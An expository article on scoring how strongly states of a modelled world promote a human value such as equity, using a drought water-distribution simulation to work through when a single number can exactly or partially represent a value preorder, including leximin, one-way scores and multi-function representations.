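# Scoring how strongly a state of the world promotes a human value such as equity

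## What a semantics function is and what it replaces

A semantics function gives every possible state of a modelled world a numerical score, which is meant to be higher the better the state promotes a chosen human value such as equity or fairness. The idea comes from value awareness engineering, a branch of AI research that tries to build programs able to reason explicitly about human values. A program can use the scores to compare, average and optimise the outcomes of its actions. The scores replace a more basic judgement, that one state is at least as good as another with respect to the value. Anyone writing or checking such a function needs to know how much of that judgement the scores preserve.

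Water distribution in a drought makes a convenient small case. In the simulation that Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, built, one tanker truck supplies four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. Take two possible states of that supply, with the villages in that order and the water in litres per person:

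- State A: 0, 300, 200, 200
- State B: 200, 300, 150, 200

In state A, where the simulation's evaluation run begins, 2,050 of the 2,335 people have exactly the same amount of water, but the 25 people of the smallest village have none. In state B, everyone has at least 150 litres. B is more equitable if we look at the worst-off person, but A is more equitable if we look at the typical gap between people, because two people chosen at random differ by about 24 litres on average in A and about 44 in B. Both are recognisable ideas of equity, but they don't yet measure how much more equitable one state is than the other.

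### States, paths and orders

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. For the water supply it has six entries: the four water levels, the truck's position and its load of water. A transition leads from one state to another through an action. Suppose the truck starts in state A and delivers a full load of 60,000 litres to the village of 1,000 people. That village gains 60 litres a head, all four villages then use water for an hour at their own rates, and the next state has levels of 0, 291, 256.5 and 184. A path is a chain of transitions.

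The judgements about a value form a relation between states, where s ⊑ s' means that s' is at least as good as s with respect to the value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, following earlier authors, assume that this relation is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive (every state is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if s' is at least as good as s, and s'' at least as good as s', then s'' is at least as good as s). A preorder need not rank every pair of states.

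One possible preorder for equity combines the two ideas above. Call s' at least as equitable as s when the worst-off person has at least as much water in s' *and* the average gap between two people is no larger. Any pair of states then falls into one of four cases:

| s ⊑ s' | s' ⊑ s | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | s' is strictly better | s is state A; s' is state A with the smallest village raised to 100 litres |
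| no | yes | s is strictly better | the same two states, swapped |
| yes | yes | tie | state A with the truck at the reservoir; state A with the truck in a village |
| no | no | incomparable | state A; state B |

Ties and incomparable pairs are easy to confuse, but a small improvement to one state tells them apart. If two states tie, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. But if each person in the smallest village gets an extra litre in state A, A is still incomparable with B, because A's worst-off person still has far less than B's and A's average gap is still smaller.

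A total preorder, or weak order, is a preorder that ranks every pair, with ties allowed. Dropping either half of the combined rule produces a total preorder, because any two worst-off levels can be put in order, and so can any two average gaps.

### Two definitions of the score

The term "semantics function" in this sense goes back to Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, who study how to choose rules for a simulated society. For a value v and a set of states S, they define it as

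f_v : S → [−1, 1],

where a score near −1 means that the state strongly opposes the value, a score near 0 that it is neutral, and a score near +1 that it strongly promotes the value. They chose a bounded range to make values comparable with one another. Without bounds, they argue, it would be hard to establish which of two values a set of rules pursues more aggressively. That the bounds are at 1 and −1 is a matter of convenience.

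Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drop the bounds. Their function is

f_v : S → ℝ,

and the only condition on it is that f_v be "directly proportional to the promotion of v". A footnote explains that the original bounds served to model both promotion and demotion, and that the theory does not need them.

This change is larger than it appears in the footnote. On the scale from −1 to 1, a single score can be interpreted by itself, since a score below zero means that the state works against the value. On an unbounded scale with no stated neutral point, a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores. Read literally, "directly proportional" means that twice the promotion gives twice the score. This assumes that promotion is a quantity that can be doubled, but up to that point the paper has introduced only an order. The phrase more likely means that more promotion gives a higher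 score.

The choice of scale affects how far apart states A and B score. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score equity as one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, which gives 0.94 for A and 0.88 for B. Montes and Sierra start from the same index (for wealth, in their case) but stretch the score to run from −1 to 1. Applied to these states, their scale would give A about 0.89 and B about 0.77. A scores higher on both scales, by 0.06 on the first and 0.12 on the second.

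### From orders to scores

The numerical score developed in stages. Early work on computational argument, in which programs justify actions by giving reasons for them, treated it as known whether a change in the world promotes or demotes a value. In *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2010) objected that people can dispute this because they give different meanings to the same value. They defined a value as a preference order so that two parties could argue about what belongs in that order.

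A companion paper, *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, defines a value as a "perspective" and gives each perspective a preorder over the possible outcomes of a decision. In its running example of buying a house, one buyer finds a central neighbourhood fun, while another, who has just won the lottery and no longer cares about cost, finds it fun to live close to nature. Both hold the value "fun" but order the houses differently. Van der Weide and colleagues explicitly allow outcomes to be incomparable, so one house may be better than another on cost, worse on centrality, equal on comfort and perhaps incomparable on fun. These comparisons don't require numbers. If a village is quieter than a suburb and a suburb is quieter than downtown, that is enough to argue that one house is better than another on quietness.

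*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) introduced degrees of preference, in a model that dates from 2019. The model describes a value by how much an agent prefers one state to another. Its function takes two states, an agent and a value, and returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the agent prefers the second state, a negative number means the agent prefers the first, and zero means the agent likes them equally. For a person who cares about equality between men and women, a move from unequal to equal pay would get a positive number. The number should depend only on properties relevant to the value, such as equal salaries or equal parental leave, but Sierra and colleagues leave the exact formula open.

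The definition can no longer record that a value leaves two states incomparable, because every pair of states gets a number and zero already stands for a tie. It also permits cycles that no preorder would allow. An agent could have positive degrees from s to s', from s' to s'' and from s'' back to s.

Montes and Sierra removed circular preferences by giving each state its own score, since numerical scores always have a consistent order. Their semantics function also belongs to the system and its designer, rather than to an individual agent as the degrees of preference in the 2019 model do.

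More recently, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, returned to the order. They define alignment with a value as a weak order over "entities", which may be states but also travel routes or the outcomes of a policy. They then assume that people have an alignment function A for each value, perhaps unknown or hard to elicit, such that e' is at least as aligned as e if and only if A(e) ≤ A(e'). This is the semantics function under a new name, with the explicit condition that its numbers match the order.

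The condition is restrictive because a weak order ranks every pair of states. The same paper notes in its introduction that human preferences may be incomplete when values are incommensurable, that is, when they share no common measure. Its definitions rule this out, both for single values and for a person's overall ranking. That assumption may be harmless for train journeys, the paper's test case, but it is much less obviously harmless for states A and B above.

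### What the number is for

The program works with numbers rather than the order mostly because the standard tools need arithmetic, even though the order comes first and people find it easier to give.

Montes and Sierra search for the tax rules that best promote a value. Their program keeps a population of candidate rule sets, picks two at random, uses the better one as a parent for new candidates, and repeats. To find the better one, it runs the simulated society many times under each rule set and averages the scores of the final states. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead average the scores of all the states along a path. They train the truck's behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward for each delivery is the equity score of the state that follows. They also set limits on the score. In their main experiment,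 an action may score at most 0.1 below the best available at that step, and any state that scores below 0.7 counts as a violation.

An order alone supports none of these operations. Suppose that a value ranks three states as bad, middling and good. The order does not determine whether an hour in the bad state followed by an hour in the good one is better than two middling hours. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the two paths the same average, while scores of 0, 0.9 and 1 keep the same order but give the middling hours a higher average. Scores make averaging possible by adding information about the size of the differences, which the designer has to get from a source other than the order.

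Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, give the same practical reason for using numbers to represent the importance that people attach to different values. They write that a partial order may be more natural for people to state, but that numbers are computationally easier and partial orders "can easily be translated into numeric values". Numbers that respect every ranking in a finite partial order are indeed easy to find, but they also impose a ranking or a tie on pairs that people left uncompared.

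### Grounding the value first

Before writing a formula, someone has to decide what the value means in the case at hand. Researchers call this grounding, and several take the idea from social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In that theory, values are concepts or beliefs that transcend specific situations, refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for evaluation. A value becomes concrete through the goals it motivates in a particular setting. Those goals serve the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

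Montes and Sierra build their functions on goals for three reasons. First, observation can show whether a goal has been met, which isn't possible for an abstract value. Second, software doesn't face evolutionary survival, so the functions can't start from the underlying needs. Third, goals let the designer control what the value means. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that their method cannot work with a value that nobody has grounded in goals.

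The same value word can lead to different goals in different settings. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) give the example of gender equality, which at work means equal recognition for equal work, in salary and career advancement, and at home means an even division of chores. They also argue that a goal that is simply true or false is too coarse for a value, so such goals should allow degrees of satisfaction, which brings them closer to a score. They leave open who should supply the designer with the goals.

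Two groups can disagree about what a value means even when they do the same kind of activity. Osman and d'Inverno describe a mutual aid community in which fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. A second community adopts the same software to support older people, who mostly ask for help and do not volunteer. Almost every older member would be acting unfairly under the original rule, so this community defines fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno keep such differences visible by arranging each value as a hierarchy, with abstract concepts at the top and properties that a computer can check at the bottom.

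How a designer grounds equity can reverse the ranking of two states. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure equity per person rather than per village, so the village of 1,050 counts 42 times as much as the village of 25. On that basis, their formula ranks state A above state B. If the same formula treats the four villages as equal units, B ranks higher, with 0.87 to A's 0.68. The water and the measure of inequality are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes only from comparing villages instead of people.

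Even when a value is well grounded, its preorder and its numerical score can disagree. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues begin with a preorder, which may leave pairs unranked, and then move to a semantics function "to simplify the computational representation". They do not state when the two agree. The natural condition is the one from 2025: s ⊑ s' if and only if f(s) ≤ f(s'). No function can satisfy this condition under the combined rule for equity, because states A and B are incomparable and any two real numbers can be compared. Scores of 0.94 for A and 0.88 for B still put A first, and a program that maximises the score will act on a ranking that is not in the preorder. The designer therefore has to find out which preorders a single number can reproduce and decide what to do about the rest.

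## Deciding whether one number can reproduce the order exactly

An exact representation is a semantics function f for which s ⊑ s' holds if and only if f(s) ≤ f(s'). One exists when the value preorder ranks every pair of states and does not have too many separate ranks. Economists worked out the precise conditions for consumer preferences, where they call f a utility function. Their proofs don't depend on what the order represents, so the results apply unchanged to equity.

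### Ranking every pair

Any function f from states to real numbers ranks every pair of states, so no such function can exactly represent a preorder that leaves some pair unranked. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, notes that this holds for any number of options.

A designer can look for the failure using only strict judgements. In a total preorder, if s' is strictly better than s, then every third state is strictly better than s or strictly worse than s' (or both). The combined rule for water breaks this condition. If A⁺ is state A with an extra litre for each person in the smallest village, then A⁺ is strictly better than A, but B is neither better than A nor worse than A⁺. No score f can reproduce these judgements, because if f(A⁺) is above f(A), then f(B) must be above f(A) or below f(A⁺).

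This test is useful because people often answer "neither is better" without saying why. Fishburn lists three possible reasons: they see no real difference, they are unsure, or they find the two options incomparable. In his example, someone who thinks the right allocation is about $1,000 prefers $955 to $950 but has no sure preference between either sum and $1,080. This is the same pattern as A, A⁺ and B, so it rules out an exact score whichever reason applies.

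Even when people compare every pair of options, one score may not reproduce their judgements exactly. In another of Fishburn's examples, someone who likes black coffee may be indifferent between no sugar and one grain, between one grain and two, and so on, but will prefer no sugar to a thousand grains. An exact score would have to be equal for each neighbouring pair but higher for no sugar than for a thousand grains, which is impossible. Here "at least as good" is not transitive, so it is not a preorder. For a finite set of options, Fishburn describes a looser fit that often works for such judgements, in which one option is strictly better than another exactly when its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

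An order based only on the worst-off level passes the test, as does one based only on the average gap. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) assume an order that also passes. From here on, we assume the order is total.

### Scoring by counting

With finitely many states, an exact score always exists, and there is a simple recipe for it. Let f(s) be the number of states that are at or below s, including s itself:

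f(s) = the number of states t with t ⊑ s.

f(s) ≤ f(s') holds exactly when s ⊑ s'. Suppose first that s ⊑ s'. By transitivity, any state at or below s is also at or below s', so f(s) ≤ f(s'). Now suppose that s ⊑ s' does not hold. Because the order is total, s' is strictly below s. Every state at or below s' is then also at or below s, and f(s) also counts s, which f(s') does not, so f(s) > f(s').

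The proof uses totality only in its second half. Without totality, the count would still agree with every judgement in the preorder, but it would also rank pairs that the preorder leaves unranked.

Here is the count for five states of the water supply, ranked by the worst-off person's level. State A becomes state C when the truck delivers to the village of 1,000 people. The delivery doesn't help the smallest village, so A and C tie.

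| State | Litres per person in the four villages | Worst-off level | States at or below it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 300, 200, 200 | 0 | A, C | 2 |
| C | 0, 291, 256.5, 184 | 0 | A, C | 2 |
| D | 100, 300, 200, 200 | 100 | A, C, D | 3 |
| B | 200, 300, 150, 200 | 150 | A, C, D, B | 4 |
| E | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200 | all five | 5 |

No state scores 1, because the two lowest states are tied and each is included in the other's count. Counting groups of tied states instead would give scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which reproduce the order just as exactly.

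### Infinitely many states in a list

If water levels are whole litres with no upper limit, infinitely many states have a worst-off level of zero. Every state then has infinitely many states at or below it, so the plain count no longer gives any state a finite score.

The states still fit into a list, though. One way is to take all the states whose four levels add up to 0, then those that add up to 1, then 2, and so on, since each total allows only finitely many states. A set whose members fit into such a list, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, is countable. The repair is to give each state a weight that shrinks along the list, and to add weights instead of counting heads:

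f(s) = the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k with sₖ ⊑ s.

The weights add up to 1, so the sum is always finite. The proof is the same as the one above, with "total weight" in place of "number". The sum for a strictly better state includes every weight in the worse state's sum, plus the better state's own weight, which is positive.

Fishburn proves the countable case differently, by scoring groups of tied states one at a time. The first group gets 0. The m-th group gets m if it ranks above every group already scored and −m if it ranks below them all. If it falls between two adjacent groups, it gets the first number between their scores in a fixed list of the rational numbers. Scores never change once assigned, which is a practical advantage over the weighted sum, where adding a state raises the scores of all states ranked at or above it.

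Tied states share a rank, so the number of ranks matters rather than the number of states. Water levels might be any real numbers, but if the value depends only on how many of the four villages have less than 100 litres per person, there are only five ranks to score.

### A continuum of states

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let the water levels be any non-negative real numbers, so the states can't all be put in a list. In the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean builds the score for a countable set state by state, much as Fishburn does, and then asks why the proof stops working for an uncountable one. The construction reaches only the states that are in the list, and any list leaves out most of the states on a continuum.

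Many orders on a continuum still have exact scores. For example, if an order compares states only by how many litres the worst-off person has, that number is an exact score. Every order with an exact score has a countable, order-dense set of marker states, meaning that whenever s' is strictly better than s, some marker m satisfies s ⊑ m ⊑ s'. For the worst-off rule, the markers can be the states in which everyone has the same rational number of litres. The state in which everyone has 150.1 litres, for instance, lies between states with worst-off levels of 150 and 150.3.

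A total preorder has an exact representation if and only if it has a countable order-dense set of this kind. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls this condition Debreu separability, after the economist Gérard Debreu, and notes that every preorder on a countable set meets it. In that case, all the states can serve as markers.

The weighted count extends to this case with one change. With the markers listed as m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, each state s gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ if mₖ is at or below s, and gets it a second time if mₖ is strictly below s. Tied states get the same weights, and a better state never gets less from any marker than a worse one. If s' is strictly better than s, some marker lies between them, possibly tied with one of them. If that marker is strictly above s, s' gets its first weight and s does not. If it ties with s, s' gets its second weight and s does not.

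Conversely, an exact score guarantees a countable set of markers. To prove this, Fishburn takes each interval of the number line with rational endpoints and picks a state whose score lies inside it, if there is one. There are countably many such intervals, so this gives countably many states, which separate almost all pairs. In each pair they miss, the two scores lie on either side of a gap, a stretch of the number line that contains no state's score. Gaps don't overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many of them, and Fishburn can add the states at their edges while keeping the set countable.

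The mathematics behind this is older than its use in economics. Georg Cantor characterised the rational numbers purely by their order, and *On the Mathematics of Thermodynamics* (2011) shows how a similar characterisation of the real line follows, with a countable order-dense subset as one of the conditions. Fishburn modelled his proof on an outline that Garrett Birkhoff published in 1948, and describes it as similar to one that Debreu gave in 1954. He also concedes that the condition "does not have a simple, intuitive interpretation", so a designer may find it hard to check.

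### Continuity as a test that is easier to apply

Debreu's conditions for a continuous score are easier to check. A score is continuous if sufficiently small changes to a state make only small changes to its score. This is desirable in a simulation because a rounding error in the water levels should not move a state far up or down the scale. The matching condition on the order is that strict judgements survive small changes to either state. If s' is strictly better than s, then every state close enough to s' is also strictly better than s, and s' is also strictly better than every state close enough to s.

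When states are described by a fixed number of real quantities, a continuous function can exactly represent any total preorder that meets this condition. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) derives the result for a wider class of spaces, in which every open set is a union of open sets from a single countable list.

Dean gives a short argument that a score exists when the states form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two states contains only states. Suppose that s' is strictly better than s and that no state lies strictly between them in the order. Then the midpoint of the line from s to s' is either at least as good as s' or no better than s. In the first case it replaces s' as the upper end of the line, and in the second it replaces s as the lower end. Repeating this halving makes the two ends converge to a single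 state. By continuity, that state is both at least as good as s' and no better than s, which is impossible. So some state always lies strictly between s and s' in the order, and by continuity so do all the states near it. Some of those have only rational entries, and the states with rational entries are countable, so they can serve as the markers.

Proving that the score can also be continuous took longer. Debreu stated his conditions in 1954, noticed an error in his proof ten years later, and repaired it with the Gap Lemma (Ouwehand, 2010, *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*). An exact score can jump where the order does not. Spanish regulations, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite, set a minimum objective of 100 litres per inhabitant per day. Suppose a designer scores each state by its worst-off level in litres and adds a 100-point bonus once that level reaches 100 litres. The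 score still matches the worst-off order exactly, but it jumps from just under 100 to 200 at the threshold. Subtracting the bonus removes the jump. Debreu's lemma guarantees that some rescaling removes such jumps if the order is continuous.

If a designer starts from a continuous formula, such as the average gap, that formula is already an exact score for the order it defines. An exact score is less likely to exist when the designer starts from a list of priorities.

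### Leximin, an equity order that no number reproduces

Leximin is such a list. It compares the worst-off person in each state, and if those two are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on until it finds a difference. If there is none, the states tie. Leximin therefore gives absolute priority to whoever has least, and whether that is morally justified is a question for the choice of formula. It looks well behaved as an order because it is transitive and ranks every pair of states.

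Leximin is not continuous, however. Suppose we list two people's water in litres, with the lower amount first. Leximin ranks (10, 100) above (10, 11) because the worst-off person has the same amount in both states and the other person has more in the first. If the worst-off person in the first state loses a single millilitre, the ranking flips, because 9.999 is less than 10. Any loss, however small, would flip it.

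An order can be discontinuous and still have an exact score. For example, an order that ranks states only by whether everyone has at least 100 litres is discontinuous, like leximin, but a score of 1 if everyone does and 0 otherwise represents it exactly. No function, continuous or not, represents leximin.

Suppose some f represents leximin exactly. For every real number a ≥ 0, consider the states (a, a+1) and (a, a+2). The second is strictly better, so f(a, a+1) < f(a, a+2), and these two scores are the endpoints of an interval. Now take any b greater than a. The worst-off person is better off in (b, b+1) than in (a, a+2), so f(a, a+2) < f(b, b+1). The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a. This gives one interval for every non-negative real number, and no two of them overlap.

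Every interval on the number line contains a rational number. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of a would get different rational numbers. But the rational numbers are countable and the non-negative real numbers are not, so there aren't enough rational numbers for every value of a, and f cannot exist.

Dean uses this argument for the dictionary-style order on pairs, which compares the first entries and, if those tie, the second. It also works for leximin, because leximin compares the worst-off person's level first. Any state ranked between (a, a+1) and (a, a+2) must have a worst-off level of exactly a, so each a needs its own marker. The same proof works with more people. In the four-village case, for example, one can give the other two villages a+10 litres each.

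### The repair on a grid

When levels vary continuously, adding the two levels with a large weight on the worst-off one cannot reproduce leximin exactly, whatever the weight. With a weight of 101, the state (10, 100) scores 1,110 and the state (10.5, 11) scores 1,071.5, although leximin prefers the second because its worst-off level is higher. A larger weight would order this pair correctly but would still fail for pairs whose worst-off levels are close enough together.

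If levels come only in whole litres from 0 to 100, closer pairs run out, and

f(s) = 101·min + max

represents leximin exactly for two people, where min is the lower level and max the higher. Suppose the worst-off person has more in s' than in s. On this grid the difference is at least one litre, which adds at least 101 points, while the other person's level can cost at most 100. So s' scores higher. If the worst-off levels are equal, the score depends on max alone, as leximin requires. The scores are equal only when both levels are. The formula is simply a two-digit number in base 101, and comparing two-digit numbers means comparing the first digit and then, if needed, the second.

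The required weight depends on the grid's spacing. If the levels come in tenths of a litre, 101 is too small, because (0, 100) scores 100 and (0.1, 0.1), which should rank higher, scores only 10.2. A weight of 1,001 works for tenths and 10,001 for hundredths, and the required weight grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

Each additional person also adds a base-101 digit to the score. With all 2,335 inhabitants of the four villages, the largest score would have 4,681 decimal digits. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers can only hold numbers of up to about 308 digits. It starts to merge neighbouring whole numbers long before that, so for this formula it is exact only for up to seven people.

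The counting recipe does much better in the water example. Everyone in a village has the same level, so there are only 101⁴, or 104,060,401, combinations of levels on the whole-litre grid. Sorting them by leximin and counting gives an exact score with at most nine digits. However, this requires sorting all of those states beforehand, while the formula needs only the state being scored.

### Many exact scores for one order

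If f represents the order exactly, then so does g(f(s)) for any strictly increasing function g, because g never changes which of two scores is higher or whether they are equal. So if there is one exact representation, there are infinitely many, and any two are related by a strictly increasing function.

Conversely, any two exact representations f and h of the same order differ only by such a rescaling. Let g map each score f(s) to h(s). This is unambiguous, because if f gives two states the same score, then the states tie, and h must also give them the same score. And g is strictly increasing, because if f(s) < f(s'), then s' is strictly better than s, so h(s) < h(s'). The function g need only be defined on scores that f assigns to some state. In the example with the 100-point bonus, the rescaling that removes the bonus need not be defined at 150, since no state has that score.

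The four columns below give the five states different scores, but all represent the worst-off order exactly. The last two columns use the weighted sum, one with the states listed in the order A, C, D, B, E and the other with that order reversed.

| State | Litres of the worst-off | Count | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, list reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| D | 100 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.219 |
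| B | 150 | 4 | 0.938 | 0.469 |
| E | 200 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

In litres, the step from D to B is as large as the step from B to E. In the first weighted sum, the step from D to B is twice as large as the step from B to E, and in the second it is half as large. The last two columns differ only because someone listed the states in a different order, which has nothing to do with equity.

### What finite computer states change

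A program stores each state in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many states. Any total preorder on those states, including leximin, therefore passes the second test and has an exact score, which the counting recipe constructs. The theorems about the continuum still matter to a designer who wants one formula that stays correct as the model's resolution improves, and leximin has no such formula.

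The score must also be stored, which brings back a version of the problem. If two people's water levels are 64-bit numbers, leximin has about 2¹²⁵ separate ranks, but a 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ different values. Any formula must therefore give some states of different rank the same score. A program that only has to compare states can avoid this by keeping each state's two levels as a sorted pair and comparing the lower levels first, then the higher levels if the lower ones are equal. A program that needs a single number has to use a longer one or restrict the water levels to a coarser grid.

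Having a finite number of states does not determine the sizes of the gaps between scores. A truck that always moves to the best-scoring state within reach makes the same choices under every column of the last table, but one that maximises the average score along its path, as in the experiments of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, may choose differently depending on the column. For example, an hour in D followed by an hour in E ties with two hours in B when measured in litres, at an average of 150. The first weighted sum favours staying in B, by 0.938 to 0.922, and the reversed list favours D and E, by 0.594 to 0.469. Gaps in the plain count also depend on which states are modelled. Adding ten more states with worst-off levels between 100 and 150 litres would widen the gap between D and B from 1 to 11, although neither state would be better or worse than before.

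## Handling states that the value does not rank

The combined rule for equity leaves states A and B unranked, so no score can represent it exactly. The Lorenz order, a standard way to compare how evenly two distributions share a total, also leaves some pairs unranked. A designer can still give every state a number, but doing so adds rankings or ties that are not in the preorder.

### What a single number adds

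Four states are enough to show the effect: A, B and E from before, and F, which is B with no water in the smallest village. The gap in the table is the average difference between two people chosen at random.

| State | Litres per person in the four villages | Worst-off level | Gap | Count | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0, 300, 150, 200 | 0 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0, 300, 200, 200 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
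| B | 200, 300, 150, 200 | 150 | 44 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the combined rule, F is worse than A and B, and E is better than both. Scoring each state by the number of states at or below it gives A and B the same score, as if they tied. Score 2 is consistent with the same judgements but puts B above A, and score 3 puts A above B. The preorder gives no reason to prefer one of these columns over the others.

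The tie in the count also depends on which states someone happened to model. Suppose the model contains a fifth state, a copy of B in which the village of 1,000 has 149 litres instead of 150. B now has one more state below it and scores 3, while A still scores 2. If the fifth state were instead a slightly worse copy of A, A would score higher than B.

### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

A designer might reply that A and B really are equally good, so that the count gets them right. The earlier comparison with A⁺ (state A with an extra litre for each person in the smallest village) shows otherwise, and philosophers call the reasoning behind it the small-improvement argument. It has four premises:

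1. A is not better than B.
2. B is not better than A.
3. A⁺ is better than A.
4. A⁺ is not better than B.

Suppose that A and B tie. A⁺ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A⁺ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A⁺, then by transitivity A would be at least as good as A⁺, which contradicts premise 3. So A⁺ is better than B, which contradicts premise 4. A and B therefore do not tie, and since neither is better, they are unranked.

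All four premises hold by definition under the combined rule. When people make the judgements, premise 4 is the most open to doubt, because someone who declines to call A⁺ better than B may just be unsure.

### Scores that respect every judgement in the preorder

A one-way representation is a function that gives tied states equal scores and gives a strictly better state a higher score than a worse one. It puts no condition on unranked pairs. Economists call it a Richter–Peleg representation. It grew out of attempts to do without the completeness axiom, which requires people to rank every pair of options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of choice between lotteries without this axiom, which he found inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. Peleg (1970), in *Utility Functions for Partially Ordered Topological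 Spaces*, gave conditions under which a partial order has such a representation when the states form a topological space, a set with a notion of closeness.

For the combined rule, one family of one-way scores is

f(s) = worst-off level − w × gap, for any positive w.

A strictly better state scores higher because its worst-off level is at least as high, its gap is no larger, and at least one of the two is better. With w = 1, A scores −24 and B scores 106. With w = 10, A scores −240 and B scores −293. The ranking of A and B reverses at about w = 7.4, and the combined rule contains no information about w.

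If f(s) is less than f(s'), then s is not at least as good as s', but s' may be better or the two may be unranked. If the scores are equal, the states may tie or be unranked. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, stress that one cannot recover the preorder from such a score.

Every preorder on a countable set of states has a one-way score, because the weighted count from the previous section still respects all its judgements. Often a designer has only a list of comparisons, which need not be transitive. For countably many states, Gorno and Monteiro show that such a list has a one-way score exactly when no chain of "at least as good" judgements that includes a strict preference returns to its starting point. Fishburn's coffee drinker fails this test, because a chain of ties links no sugar to a thousand grains, yet the drinker strictly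 prefers one of these to the other.

On a continuum, a preorder has a one-way score if and only if there are countably many sets of states U₁, U₂, … such that each set contains every state at least as good as one of its members, and whenever one state is strictly better than another, some set contains the better state but not the worse one. Given such sets, a designer can add 2⁻ⁿ to a state's score for each Uₙ that contains it. Conversely, if f is a one-way score, the sets {s : f(s) > q} for rational q have both properties.

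Leximin has no one-way score, because a one-way score for a total preorder is also an exact score, and leximin has none. Some very incomplete orders also lack a one-way score. Suppose infinitely many generations each have a welfare level between 0 and 1. One future is at least as good as another if the welfare levels of finitely many of its generations can be rearranged so that every generation has at least as much welfare as in the other future. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can both stay the same under such rearrangements and rise whenever some generation gains and none loses. Gorno and Monteiro show that a score is a one-way score for this order exactly when it meets those two conditions, so the order has no one-way score. With finitely many generations, total welfare meets both conditions.

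### What maximising a one-way score hides

A state is undominated if no available state is strictly better. Any available state s with the highest one-way score f(s) is undominated, because a strictly better available state t would have a higher score f(t). A program that maximises a one-way score therefore never picks a state when a strictly better one is available.

But a one-way score may select only one of several undominated states. If the truck can reach either A or B, the score with w = 1 selects B and the score with w = 10 selects A. Neither output shows that the other state was also undominated. D. J. White proved in 1980 that, if a preorder has any one-way score, its undominated states are exactly those that some one-way score selects. Gorno and Monteiro add that, for each state, a single one-way score gives it the top score, possibly tied, in every set where it is undominated.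 So a designer who favours a particular undominated state can always find a valid score that favours it.

It would help if one score gave all the undominated states the joint highest value. Such a score exists for a fixed set of available states, but it may not exist for a truck whose options change every hour. A small example by Gorno and Monteiro, applied to the water states, shows why. If A⁺ and B are the only options, both are undominated, so they need equal scores. The same is true if A and B are the only options. A⁺ and A must then have equal scores, although A⁺ is strictly better.

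Lotteries complicate White's result. Aumann claimed in 1962 that an undominated lottery over finitely many outcomes always maximises the expected value of some suitable score. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that the theorem was false as stated. He recovered it for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions, and for others under a stronger continuity assumption.

### Representing the preorder with several functions

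A set of functions represents a preorder if s ⊑ s' holds exactly when every function in the set scores s' at least as high as s. The combined rule needs two functions, the worst-off level and the negative of the gap, which together preserve the whole preorder. Two states tie if both functions score them equally. State s' is strictly better than s if at least one function scores it higher and neither scores it lower. The states are unranked if one function scores s higher and the other scores s' higher.

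Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, studied such lists of numbers as scores for preferences that are "not too incomplete". In the four-state table, score 2 and score 3 also form such a representation, since they agree on every pair except A and B. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial representations of orderings*, describe the general version for finite orders without ties, in which all the numberings of the states from 1 to n that respect the order together represent it. That can be far more functions than necessary. Ten mutually unranked states have 3,628,800 numberings, but any one of them and its reverse would be enough.

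Every preorder has a representation by several functions, whatever the number of states. For each state x, define

fₓ(s) = 1 if x ⊑ s, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that s ⊑ s'. If fₓ(s) = 1, then x ⊑ s, so by transitivity x ⊑ s' and fₓ(s') = 1. So no function scores s' lower than s. Conversely, suppose that no function scores s' lower than s. Since s ⊑ s, fₛ(s) = 1, so fₛ(s') = 1 too, which means that s ⊑ s'.

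For the four states, the functions are:

| State | f_F | f_A | f_B | f_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The functions f_A and f_B rank A and B in opposite orders, as they should. Adding the two functions gives the count from the first table, in which A and B tie.

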